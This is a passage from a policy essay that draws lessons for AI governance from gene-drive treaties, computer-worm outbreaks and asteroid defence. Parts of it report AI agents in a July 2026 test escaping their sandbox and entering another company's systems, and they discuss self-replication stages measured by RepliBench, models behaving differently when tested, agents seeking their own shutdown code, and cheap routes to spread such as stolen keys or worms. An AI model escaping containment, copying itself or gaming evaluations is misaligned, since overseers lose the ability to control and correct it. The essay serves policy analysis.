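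A short equation gives the speed. Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all gene copies at that place in the population, and let e be the conversion efficiency, the fraction of cases in which the cutting and copying succeed. If the insects mate at random, a share q² of them has two copies of the drive and a share 2q(1−q) has one. Those with two copies pass the drive to all their offspring, and those with one pass it to a fraction (1+e)/2. If the drive doesn't reduce the number of offspring, its frequency in the next generation is

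q' = q² + q(1−q)(1+e)

With e = 0, this reduces to q' = q, and the gene's frequency stays the same. With e = 0.9, a drive that starts at 1% reaches about 1.9% after one generation, 6.7% after three and 22% after five. It passes 50% in the seventh generation, reaching 58%, and is near 95% in the ninth.

Releasing fewer insects does little to slow a gene drive. If the drive starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, it passes 50% in the fourteenth generation, only seven generations later. A limit on the number of insects in a trial is therefore a poor safeguard, although a very small group may die out by chance.

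Real drives face obstacles that the equation leaves out. Some are meant to shrink the population, so they do reduce the number of offspring. Wild mosquitoes don't form one well-mixed population, and faulty repairs can leave a sequence that the enzyme no longer recognises, which makes the insect's descendants resistant. Still, in 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive had reached every mosquito in its laboratory cages within 7 to 11 generations, after which the caged populations collapsed.

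### One release, many countries

Advance informed agreement applies only when someone plans to export something. If one country releases gene-drive mosquitoes and they fly into the next, there is no exporter, no importer and no shipment to hold back. The Protocol defines export as an *intentional* movement across a border. A neighbour could argue that the crossing was intentional, since the releasing country expected it and perhaps hoped for it. If that argument fails, the neighbour has only Article 17, which entitles it to a warning and a consultation. It is entitled to these only if the mosquitoes are likely to do significant harm, and a government that has just approved their release will probably think them harmless.

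The deadlines are also too long for a gene drive. The mosquitoes that carry most of Africa's malaria can produce a new generation in a month or less. At one a month, the 270 days allowed for a decision cover nine generations, enough for the drive in the example to go from 1% to about 95%. The neighbour's decision might not be due until nearly every mosquito on its side of the border carried the drive.

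Requiring every affected country to agree beforehand would solve this, but it would let the most cautious government decide for the whole region. If 20 countries share a mosquito species and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a release, all 20 would agree only about 12% of the time. Letting any country go ahead alone would leave the decision to the least cautious government. If each of the 20 has a 5% chance of releasing the mosquitoes, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A regional body that decided by majority would avoid both extremes, but the Protocol doesn't create one.

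### What governments have decided

In November 2018, the CBD's members called on governments to consider releasing gene drives, even for experiments, only under three conditions. Scientists must have assessed the risks case by case, measures to manage them must be in place, and, where appropriate, the organisers must have sought or obtained the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The decision is not binding and, like the Protocol, does not clearly address the consent of neighbouring states.

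In 2024, governments meeting in Cali, Colombia, welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports such research. They had also kept their earlier, general guidance on risk assessment voluntary, noting in a decision published by the Convention on Biological Diversity that it "does not impose any obligations".

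Burkina Faso went further in August 2025, when its government stopped all of Target Malaria's work in the country and ordered the group to destroy its samples. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, had released modified male mosquitoes in a village there within the previous two weeks. The mosquitoes fathered mostly sons but carried no gene drive, and the researchers expected the modification to fade from the population.

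Two months later, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. It instead adopted a policy that allows case-by-case assessment, though IUCN votes do not bind states.

The CBD's members returned to the subject in Nairobi in summer 2026, during talks on synthetic biology, the design and modification of living things with genetic engineering and related methods. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026) reports "widespread consensus" on the subject, but this summary by the secretariat seems to overstate the agreement. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, describe a deadlock, with Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposing a new expert group that Egypt, South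 Africa and Tanzania wanted. They write for the Third World Network, a campaign group that favours strict rules, but their account of who said what is specific, and Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) also describes intense debate.

Governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms at their conference in Yerevan, which ended on 31 October. They were among the meeting's nearly 50 decisions, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

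### Precaution and the cost of delay

The first argument for precaution is that nobody knows how to recall a gene drive. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but that release would also be irreversible. A drive could also spread to closely related mosquitoes that interbreed with the target species, or remove an insect that other animals eat. The people who bear these risks may have little say. Down To Earth points out that a few rich countries and companies hold most of the advanced research and patents, so poorer countries could take the risks without sharing in the benefits.

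Sirinathsinghji and Lim add that the CBD's expert group found few demonstrated benefits of synthetic biology for biodiversity, and that some members disputed even those. This is a fair point about conservation projects, but it has little bearing on malaria projects, where the expected benefit is to human health.

However, the precautionary clause addresses only the harm that an organism might do, not the harm that continues without it. Malaria, for example, kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a gene drive could prevent a fifth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 120,000 more deaths. Even if the drive had only a 10% chance of working, the expected toll would be 12,000 deaths for each year of delay.

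Whether to wait depends on what the delay would achieve. Suppose another year of tests would lower the chance of a grave, irreversible harm from 2% to 1%, but the delay would lead to an expected 12,000 deaths. The year is worthwhile if the harm would be at least as bad as 1.2 million deaths. A year without tests would lead to the same expected deaths without reducing the risk. The Protocol tends to favour using the time, since under Article 16 states should try to observe each modified organism for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time before using it. By this standard, Burkina Faso's decision is hard to defend as precaution, because it ended a trial of mosquitoes without a gene drive, which might have taught regulators something at fairly low risk. But the government was entitled to make that decision, and a consent rule would be worthless if it applied only to governments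 that were likely to agree.

### Applying the rules to AI

How well these rules fit AI depends on how a developer releases a model. A model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles the maize seed. A foreign government could ask for evidence before admitting it, refuse if the evidence was weak, and change its decision later, as Article 12 of the Protocol allows when new scientific information appears. The developer could then cut off users in that country. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like a gene drive, because once one country permits its release, people in every other country can get it. Consent therefore means little unless governments give it jointly before the weights are published.

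Applying the Protocol's exemption for contained use to AI would be dangerous, because a treaty that regulated only releases would not have covered OpenAI's July test until the agents got out. But the Protocol counts use as contained only if specific measures "effectively limit" the organism's contact with the outside world. A sandbox that shared a package store with the internet would have failed that requirement, and an inspector could have established this before the test began.

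Annex III's method transfers only in part. It requires assessors to judge an organism in the environment that will receive it. This suits AI agents well, because OpenAI's own test suggested that their behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and software around the model. But assessors of a modified mosquito can start from decades of knowledge about ordinary mosquitoes, whereas assessors of a new AI model must compare it with earlier models, which may have been less well understood than mosquitoes and less capable than the new model.

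The Protocol has a sensible rule on trade secrets. A company can ask the importing state to keep commercial details confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans. AI developers could accept a similar rule, which would at least give a country the emergency plan if an agent were running out of control on its servers.

The most useful element of these rules for AI is a duty that continues after the maker has lost control. Under a version of the Supplementary Protocol for AI, a developer would have to help contain an escaped system as well as pay for the work. An AI treaty should explicitly name the developer, because the Supplementary Protocol defines an operator as someone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and a developer whose system had escaped could say it no longer had control.

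Under Article 25 of the Protocol, a country that receives an illegal shipment can ask the country of origin to take it back or destroy it. With an AI model, either remedy would require finding every copy, which may not be possible even if someone pays for the clean-up.

### Exporters outside the treaty

The United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of modified crops, have not joined the Protocol. The United States cannot currently join because it has not ratified the CBD, and only CBD members may join the Protocol. Brazil, another very large grower, has joined.

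The absence of these exporters weakens the consent rule less than it weakens Article 17. A country can refuse American seed under its own law whether or not the United States is a member, and a company that wants the sale has to supply the evidence. But Article 17's duty to warn falls on the state where the escape happens, and it does not bind states outside the treaty. An AI treaty without the United States would have the same weakness.

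Staying out of the Protocol also helped the exporters in a trade dispute. In 2003 the same three countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union was delaying approvals of modified crops. The Union cited the Protocol in its defence. In 2006 the WTO panel found that the Union had caused undue delay, and declined to apply the Protocol because many WTO members, including the three complainants, had not joined it. Governments that want the right to refuse a foreign AI model would be wise to settle in advance how that right relates to trade law.

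### An organism that does not plan

Like a virus, a modified organism can adapt through selection but does not anticipate controls. A modified mosquito does not plan its escape or change its behaviour during the observation period to pass the assessment. Article 16's observation period works for that reason, and it would work less well for an AI model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

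Biologists can also use an organism's own biology to contain it. Some laboratories keep tropical mosquitoes in cold countries, where any that escaped would die in winter. Others split a gene drive into parts on different chromosomes, so that it stops spreading once one part has disappeared from the population. A mutation might defeat such a limit by accident, whereas an AI agent with access to its own software could search for the code meant to switch it off.

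## Computer worms that escaped their makers

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. It needs no human help once released, unlike a computer virus in the strict sense, which spreads when someone opens a file or inserts a disk. Several worms have spread much further than their makers intended. Governments never wrote a control regime for them, so the history of worms is a fair guide to what happens when software spreads across borders and no international body is responsible for stopping it.

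### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. He wanted to show how poor network security was. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he meant the worm to spread widely without disrupting anyone's use of their computers.

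Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the program checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris expected defenders to set their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made the worm install another copy after every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies accumulated, and many computers slowed to a halt or crashed. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

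The damage came from a feature designed to defeat a countermeasure. Morris, rather than the worm, had anticipated that countermeasure, and the worm could not correct his miscalculation once it was running.

Newspapers reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone then applied the 10% to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

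University experts did most of the work to stop the worm. Students at Berkeley noticed it first and warned the rest of the network, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Berkeley programmers posted repairs for the flaws it exploited, and most sites were free of it by the evening of 4 November. Many sites had disconnected from the internet, which protected them but cut them off from news of the repairs. GAO found that people who detected the worm had not known whom to tell.

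Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call, but it had "no authority" beyond making recommendations. Hundreds of such teams now exist worldwide, and many exchange warnings through an international forum founded in 1990.

A jury convicted Morris, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that he had not intended any damage, but the Second Circuit held that the law required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage. This rule is fairly broad, but it still requires a person who deliberately broke in. As far as anyone knows, no OpenAI employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

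### Stuxnet and NotPetya

A Belarusian security company discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. The worm's makers had designed it to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged making it.

Stuxnet's makers limited its damage much more successfully than its spread. An infected memory stick was supposed to infect no more than three computers, and the worm was set to stop spreading after a date in 2012. It still reached about 100,000 computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. It did little harm outside Iran because its destructive part ran only when it found equipment arranged like that at Natanz.

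In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya worm in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The worm soon spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks in other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered a vital set of network records only because a power cut had disconnected the copy in its Ghana office. The White House later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

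The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, although the worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. It isn't clear whether the attackers misjudged how far it would spread or did not care. Either way, it was misuse from the start, and its makers could no longer confine the damage. An agency with separate departments for misuse and loss of control would have had trouble deciding which one should handle the case.

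### How fast a worm grows

The simplest model of a worm comes from the study of epidemics:

di/dt = K·i(1−i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the initial rate at which one infected machine infects others. While i is small, growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K. Growth slows later because more of the worm's attempts hit machines it has already infected.

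SQL Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, is the best-known example of a fast worm. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. That makes the exponential growth rate, K, about 4.9 per minute. (They give a rate of 7 per minute, which matches the number of doublings per minute, not K.) Infections by the Code Red worm of 2001 doubled every 37 minutes. The calculated times below assume that each worm started from one machine.

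| | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | at least 75,000 | over 359,000 |
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 37 minutes |
| K | 4.9 per minute | 1.1 per hour |
| Calculated time to infect half | 2 min 18 s | 11 hours |
| Calculated time to infect 90% | 2 min 45 s | 13 hours |

Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, even though its traffic clogged the networks and slowed its own spread. It carried no destructive instructions, but the traffic alone disrupted bank machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

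Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was easy because few other programs needed that kind of traffic. But the blocking only relieved the congestion, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. By the equation, defenders would have had to stop Slammer completely within 81 seconds of the first infection to confine it to 1% of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that only automatic defences could work at that speed.

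Treaty deadlines are much longer than the time a fast worm takes to spread. The International Health Regulations allow a state up to three days to notify WHO, more than 400 times as long as Slammer took to spread. Even Code Red would have nearly finished spreading before a 24-hour deadline expired, according to the equation. A treaty can still help with the clean-up or require companies to install automatic defences beforehand, but its notification procedure cannot stop the first wave of a fast worm.

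Most worms leave defenders somewhat more time. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how quickly defenders must react to contain self-spreading code. In simulations of a worm that tried ten addresses a second, defenders could limit it to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day if they began blocking infected machines within 25 minutes. With filters that recognised the worm itself, they had three hours. By comparison, each machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

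### Who stopped the worms

Software makers often had a patch for a flaw before a worm exploited it. Slammer used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. Owners may not know that a patch exists, or may fear that it will break something else. After the Morris worm, one manufacturer told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 different patches because the company sold several kinds of computer.

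Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, took longer to fight. It infected millions of computers and turned off their security updates. Each day it also generated a list of 250 internet addresses, where infected machines looked for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to send commands, so the defenders tried to block all of them. About two dozen technology companies, along with universities and institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group to do this (Infosecurity Magazine, *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*).

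The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. Blocking them required cooperation from the registries that manage those domains, many of which had never worked together. The *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, the private non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, lists trust as a critical part of the effort. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information about the author, but the group never identified anyone.

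*Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, from iTnews, reports that the group considered its biggest success to be that the author never gained control of the infected machines. That is a little generous, because the later version also let infected machines pass instructions directly to each other, and ICANN records that another variant became active on already infected machines in April 2009. The group said its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. This was harder than blocking addresses because it required action from millions of owners rather than agreement among a few hundred organisations.

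The WannaCry worm stopped largely by luck. On 12 May 2017 it began locking files around the world, and it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered internet address. He registered the address for about $10 so that he could count the infections. The worm stopped whenever it could reach the address, so he unintentionally halted most of the outbreak. Within days, people released altered versions that used other addresses or skipped the check.

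Volunteers, companies and response teams carried out these responses, and no treaty body led any of them. They acted because they had the skills and access, without waiting to learn who was responsible. But this approach depends on people noticing a worm and being willing to work on it. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), published before Slammer, argued for a counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control for worms. Governments have since set up many national centres, but none has authority over the whole internet.

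### What the UN has added

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, and it should not attack another state's emergency response teams. It should also respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious activity from its territory affects another state's critical infrastructure.

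The duty to respond is the most useful of these for AI, because a government could carry it out even if it had not caused the problem. The duty not to knowingly allow misuse of territory is narrower, since it would not cover a state whose companies had lost control of an AI system without realizing it. All the norms are voluntary, and NotPetya appeared less than two years after governments endorsed them.

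The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It will bind its members, but needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Members will have to make it a crime to break into a computer system, damage data or seriously disrupt a system, when someone does so "intentionally and without right". They will also have to run around-the-clock contact points and be able to order companies to preserve data.

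Like the criminal provisions on nuclear material, the convention's offences require that a person intended the act. If no person intended an AI system's break-in, prosecutors could perhaps charge someone under a national law against recklessness, but the convention does not require states to have one.

The convention's emergency procedures could still be useful. A break-in by a runaway AI system would look like a crime at first, so the police could open an investigation and ask another country to preserve the server logs. The logs would still exist even if the police later found that no one had intended the break-in. But the criminal case would then collapse while the system was still running, and the convention, which deals with evidence and offenders, makes nobody responsible for shutting a program down.

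### When the program can choose new means

Slammer had one way into a computer, and Morris's worm had four. Once owners had closed those holes, the worms could not look for others. A small change to the equation expresses this. If v is the fraction of machines that are still vulnerable, then

di/dt = K·i(v−i)

Each repair reduces the number of machines a worm can infect, and new infections stop when that number reaches zero. An AI agent that finds a new flaw raises the number again, so defenders could keep repairing flaws without stopping its spread.

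Conficker's author saw what the defenders were doing and released a version that got around them by generating far more addresses and linking the infected machines directly. The author was human and took weeks over each new version. An AI agent that could study the defences and rewrite its own tools might do the same in hours. The OpenAI agents in July found a new way out after staff had closed an earlier one, though they did not copy their own model to the machines they reached.

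The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without help. It tests these skills one at a time in a benchmark called RepliBench, with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. The tasks fall into four groups:

- obtaining the model's weights;
- obtaining computing power, for example by passing a cloud company's identity checks;
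- copying the model onto that hardware;
- keeping it running there.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in the benchmark. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new hardware and stay there.

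UK AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. It said that a model that passed every task might still be unable to replicate. The benchmark is more useful for ruling out self-replication, since a model that fails an essential step probably cannot do it.

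A rough calculation supports this caution, up to a point. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. But over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 94%. Real attempts would not be independent, because one failure could alert the cloud company, or the same obstacle could defeat every attempt. Still, a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring when a developer runs thousands of agents.

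The published results also end in 2025, before the models involved in the July 2026 incident existed. They are useful for showing the trend but are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What an AI system needs to copy itself

The strongest reason to expect AI systems to spread more slowly than worms is their size. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single packet of internet traffic. A one-terabyte model is more than two billion times larger and needs at least 13 H100 chips to hold its weights, so nearly all the machines Slammer infected would have been useless to it.

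Copying also takes time. Suppose each copy of the model sends out one new copy at a time and always finds suitable hardware. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the number of copies would double every 22 hours, and one copy would become about 1,000 in nine days. Over a connection a hundred times faster, which is common in data centres, reaching 1,000 copies would take a little over two hours.

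Hardware would probably run out first. A thousand copies would need 13,000 H100 chips, which would cost $32,500 an hour to rent at an assumed $2.50 per chip. An AI system would have to earn or steal that money, or take over chips whose owners would notice that their own work had stopped. A handful of copies, at about $24,000 a month each, could be much harder to find. Smaller models need less hardware, but for now they are less capable.

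These limits apply to the model's weights. An agent could instead copy only its instructions and a stolen access key to another server, and keep using the model where it already runs. The developer could stop all such copies at once by cancelling the key, if it noticed them. An agent could also write an ordinary worm, which would be small enough to run almost anywhere and could spread as fast as Slammer. Shutting down the model would not stop that worm, and defenders would have to repair millions of machines, as they did with earlier worms.

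## Asteroid defence and threats with no human adversary

Nobody makes or steers an asteroid, whereas somebody wrote each of those worms, even where nobody ever identified the author. Governments have still agreed who watches for asteroids, when to raise the alarm and when to start planning a response, but not who would decide to act.

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows and sent more than 1,000 people to hospital. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) recounts that a UN team had been studying the asteroid threat since 2001, so its recommendations were ready, and that in December 2013 the General Assembly welcomed plans for two new bodies.

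The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. Its members must share their findings publicly. By 2023 it had more than 40 members, including NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA), China's space agency, a Russian observatory and some skilled amateurs. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which had 18 member space agencies in 2023, studies how to deflect an asteroid. The UN recommended SMPAG, but it is not part of the UN and no treaty created it. It makes non-binding decisions by consensus, which the Outer Space Institute considers well suited to agencies whose governments distrust each other.

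### When to warn and when to plan

In February 2017, the members of SMPAG agreed on three thresholds for action on potential impacts by near-Earth objects (NEOs), which are listed in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

| Step | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any |
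| Governments prepare on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

Mission planning starts at a lower impact probability than preparation on the ground because a spacecraft takes years to build and fly. Emergency planners first need to know roughly where the asteroid would fall, which astronomers can usually tell them only when the probability is higher.

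SMPAG describes the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. If every warning came at exactly 1%, about 99 in 100 would be false alarms. Governments can tolerate this because the first response to a warning is to book more telescope time.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real test in 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the case from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid, which had passed Earth two days earlier. NASA, ESA and an Italian group, NEODyS, each calculated its orbit separately and found about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

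By 27 January all three put the probability of impact above 1%. Two days later IAWN sent SMPAG and the UN its first notification outside an exercise, and the UN passed it on to member states the next day. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3%, a likely size of 40–90 metres and possible blast damage up to 50 km from the impact site. The corridor at risk ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

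At an estimated 60 metres or so, the asteroid was also large enough to meet the criteria for mission planning. But SMPAG decided on 5 February that specific recommendations would be premature, and that it would review the case by early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. The thresholds are only guidance, so this decision was consistent with them, and waiting would have caused little delay if the danger had proved real.

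NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, and ESA's peaked at 2.8%. Within days, new observations had ruled out almost every possible orbit that would hit Earth. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004% and ended the alert.

An impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 on the Moon remained possible, and its estimated probability reached 4.3%. Most astronomers assumed they could not see the asteroid again until 2028, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) explains that a team found two brief opportunities to photograph it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. The new measurements ruled out a lunar impact, and NASA (2026) expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km from the Moon.

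The warning system had some luck. According to a radar specialist whom Borzych interviewed, the giant radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico would probably have settled the matter early on, but it had collapsed in 2020. The remaining radar, in California, could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, before NASA had confirmed that the asteroid posed any notable risk. In January, wildfires closed the NASA laboratory that calculates asteroid orbits, and its work on 2024 YR4 depended largely on one analyst working from home in Idaho. The two other centres could have continued without him.

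### Why the probability rose before it fell

The estimated probability of impact rose because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's orbit, which stayed the same. As ESA (2025) explained at the time, the region in which the asteroid might be was shrinking, and Earth took up a growing share of it.

Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.3 million km long, with every point equally likely and Earth somewhere on the line. Earth is about 12,750 km across, so the probability of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 425,000 km and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3%. If the next observations shorten the line to 100,000 km and Earth lies outside it, the probability drops to zero.

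For an asteroid that is going to hit, the line would close in on Earth and the probability would climb to 100%. The early rise looks the same whether or not the asteroid will hit, but there is a limit to how often it can continue. In its January notification, IAWN said that the probability might reach "a couple tens of percent". If the estimates are sound, at most 6.5% of asteroids at 1.3% can reach 20%, because a fifth of those that reach 20% will hit, and a fifth of 6.5% is 1.3%.

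### How to move an asteroid

On 26 September 2022, NASA tested one method of deflecting asteroids by crashing its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 170 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. NASA chose a pair because telescopes can time the smaller body's orbit from regular dips in the pair's brightness.

The change in an asteroid's speed after such a crash is

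Δv = β·v·m/M

Here v is the spacecraft's speed relative to the asteroid, m is its mass and M is the asteroid's mass. The factor β accounts for rock thrown off by the impact, which pushes the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket. Byers and Boley give a spacecraft mass of 500 kg, a speed of 6.6 km per second and a mass of about 5 billion kg for Dimorphos. With these figures and no debris (β = 1), the asteroid's velocity changes by 0.66 millimetres per second.

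NASA's DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The impact changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, far more than the spacecraft's momentum alone would have done, so most of the push came from the debris thrown off.

Such a small change is useful only if it comes early. To move an asteroid's closest approach by one Earth radius, Byers and Boley estimate that it needs a change of roughly

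Δv = (3.5 cm per second)/T

where T is the number of years between the push and the expected impact. For a push like DART's, T is about 13 years. 2024 YR4 is much lighter than Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would have moved it far more, but might also have broken it up.

In a 2019 exercise, space agencies had eight years to stop a simulated asteroid heading for Denver. They sent six spacecraft, three of which reached it, and most of the asteroid missed Earth. But one impact broke off a 60-metre fragment, which destroyed New York in the scenario. The participants had not agreed in time to send a nuclear explosive, even as a backup.

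### Who would decide, and the law on nuclear explosives

SMPAG can recommend a mission but cannot order one. The decision would fall to governments, acting alone or together. A legal working group noted that the UN Security Council could authorise or even require a mission if it found a "threat to the peace" (summarised in SMPAG, 2021). But a permanent member could veto that, and the General Assembly can only make recommendations. No body therefore has a standing mandate to decide on a deflection. The group also found no general duty to help another state in any particular way, so a country without rockets would depend on the goodwill of those that have them.

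A nuclear explosion near an asteroid would vaporise part of its surface, and the escaping vapour would push the rest away. A 2007 NASA report judged this method 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it studied. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. Lawyers who examined the question concluded that a peaceful purpose does not exempt a nuclear device from this rule. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also prohibits its members from carrying out any nuclear explosion in space.

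A state might still plead necessity, but it would have to show that the danger was grave, imminent and clearly established, that it had no other way to stop the asteroid, and that its action did not seriously harm other states' essential interests. These conditions encourage governments to wait, even though an asteroid is easier to deflect early. Security Council authorisation would avoid the problem, because duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

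### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that technology that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so a government would have far more opportunities to misuse the technology than to use it for defence. They thought it safer to search for asteroids first and build a deflection system only once there was a real threat.

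The danger seems small for a method like DART's. An asteroid passing at the Moon's distance would miss Earth by about 60 Earth radii. To make it hit with ten years' notice, an attacker would have to change its speed by about 21 centimetres per second, almost 80 times what DART achieved. The attacker would also need precise aim, while a defender only needs the asteroid to miss. Astronomers around the world could watch the orbit change for years, and a state that wants to destroy a city has quicker weapons. The dilemma is more serious for nuclear explosives, which can deliver a larger push, especially if states kept them ready in space.

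An accidental redirection is more likely than a malicious one. If a push is too weak, the asteroid still hits Earth, but somewhere else. A failed mission to deflect 2024 YR4 might have moved the impact from one continent to another. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage the spacecraft causes on the ground, even if the state took every reasonable precaution. The legal working group thinks this rule would normally cover a diverted asteroid, though a government could argue that the asteroid, not the spacecraft, caused the damage.

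The dilemma would be more acute for an AI agency. A tool that can shut down a runaway AI system on any server can also shut down a rival's hospitals or power stations, and it would not need a rocket or ten years to do so. Governments would have to decide who may use such a tool before anyone builds it.

### What AI governance could borrow

The most useful practice to copy is setting thresholds in advance. When the impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1%, nobody had to argue about whether that was serious, because the space agencies had settled the question eight years earlier. A new US administration had taken office a week before, and NASA's main difficulty was finding out whom to notify. Capability thresholds for AI models could serve a similar purpose.

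Independent calculation would also help. Three centres each calculated the asteroid's orbit using their own methods and data that anyone could check. By contrast, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about the July attack on Hugging Face.

IAWN can also issue a warning that proves wrong with little fear of the consequences. The legal working group found that a state that gives a careful warning in good faith is not liable under international law if the asteroid misses, though national courts might still hear claims. An AI agency would need similar protection, or its staff would delay warnings until they were certain.

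Rivals cooperate more easily when none of them is accused of posing the threat. The *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (SMPAG, 2025) lists China's space agency among those present in October 2025, but not NASA or its Russian counterpart. A US government shutdown at the time probably explains NASA's absence, but a system that relies heavily on American telescopes and analysts is vulnerable to such gaps.

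Asteroids are nevertheless a much easier problem than AI. Astronomers can calculate most orbits about a century ahead from well-known laws, and each new observation improves the forecast. Nobody can say that an AI model has a 1.3% chance of escaping its developer's control, because its behaviour varies too much with its setting.

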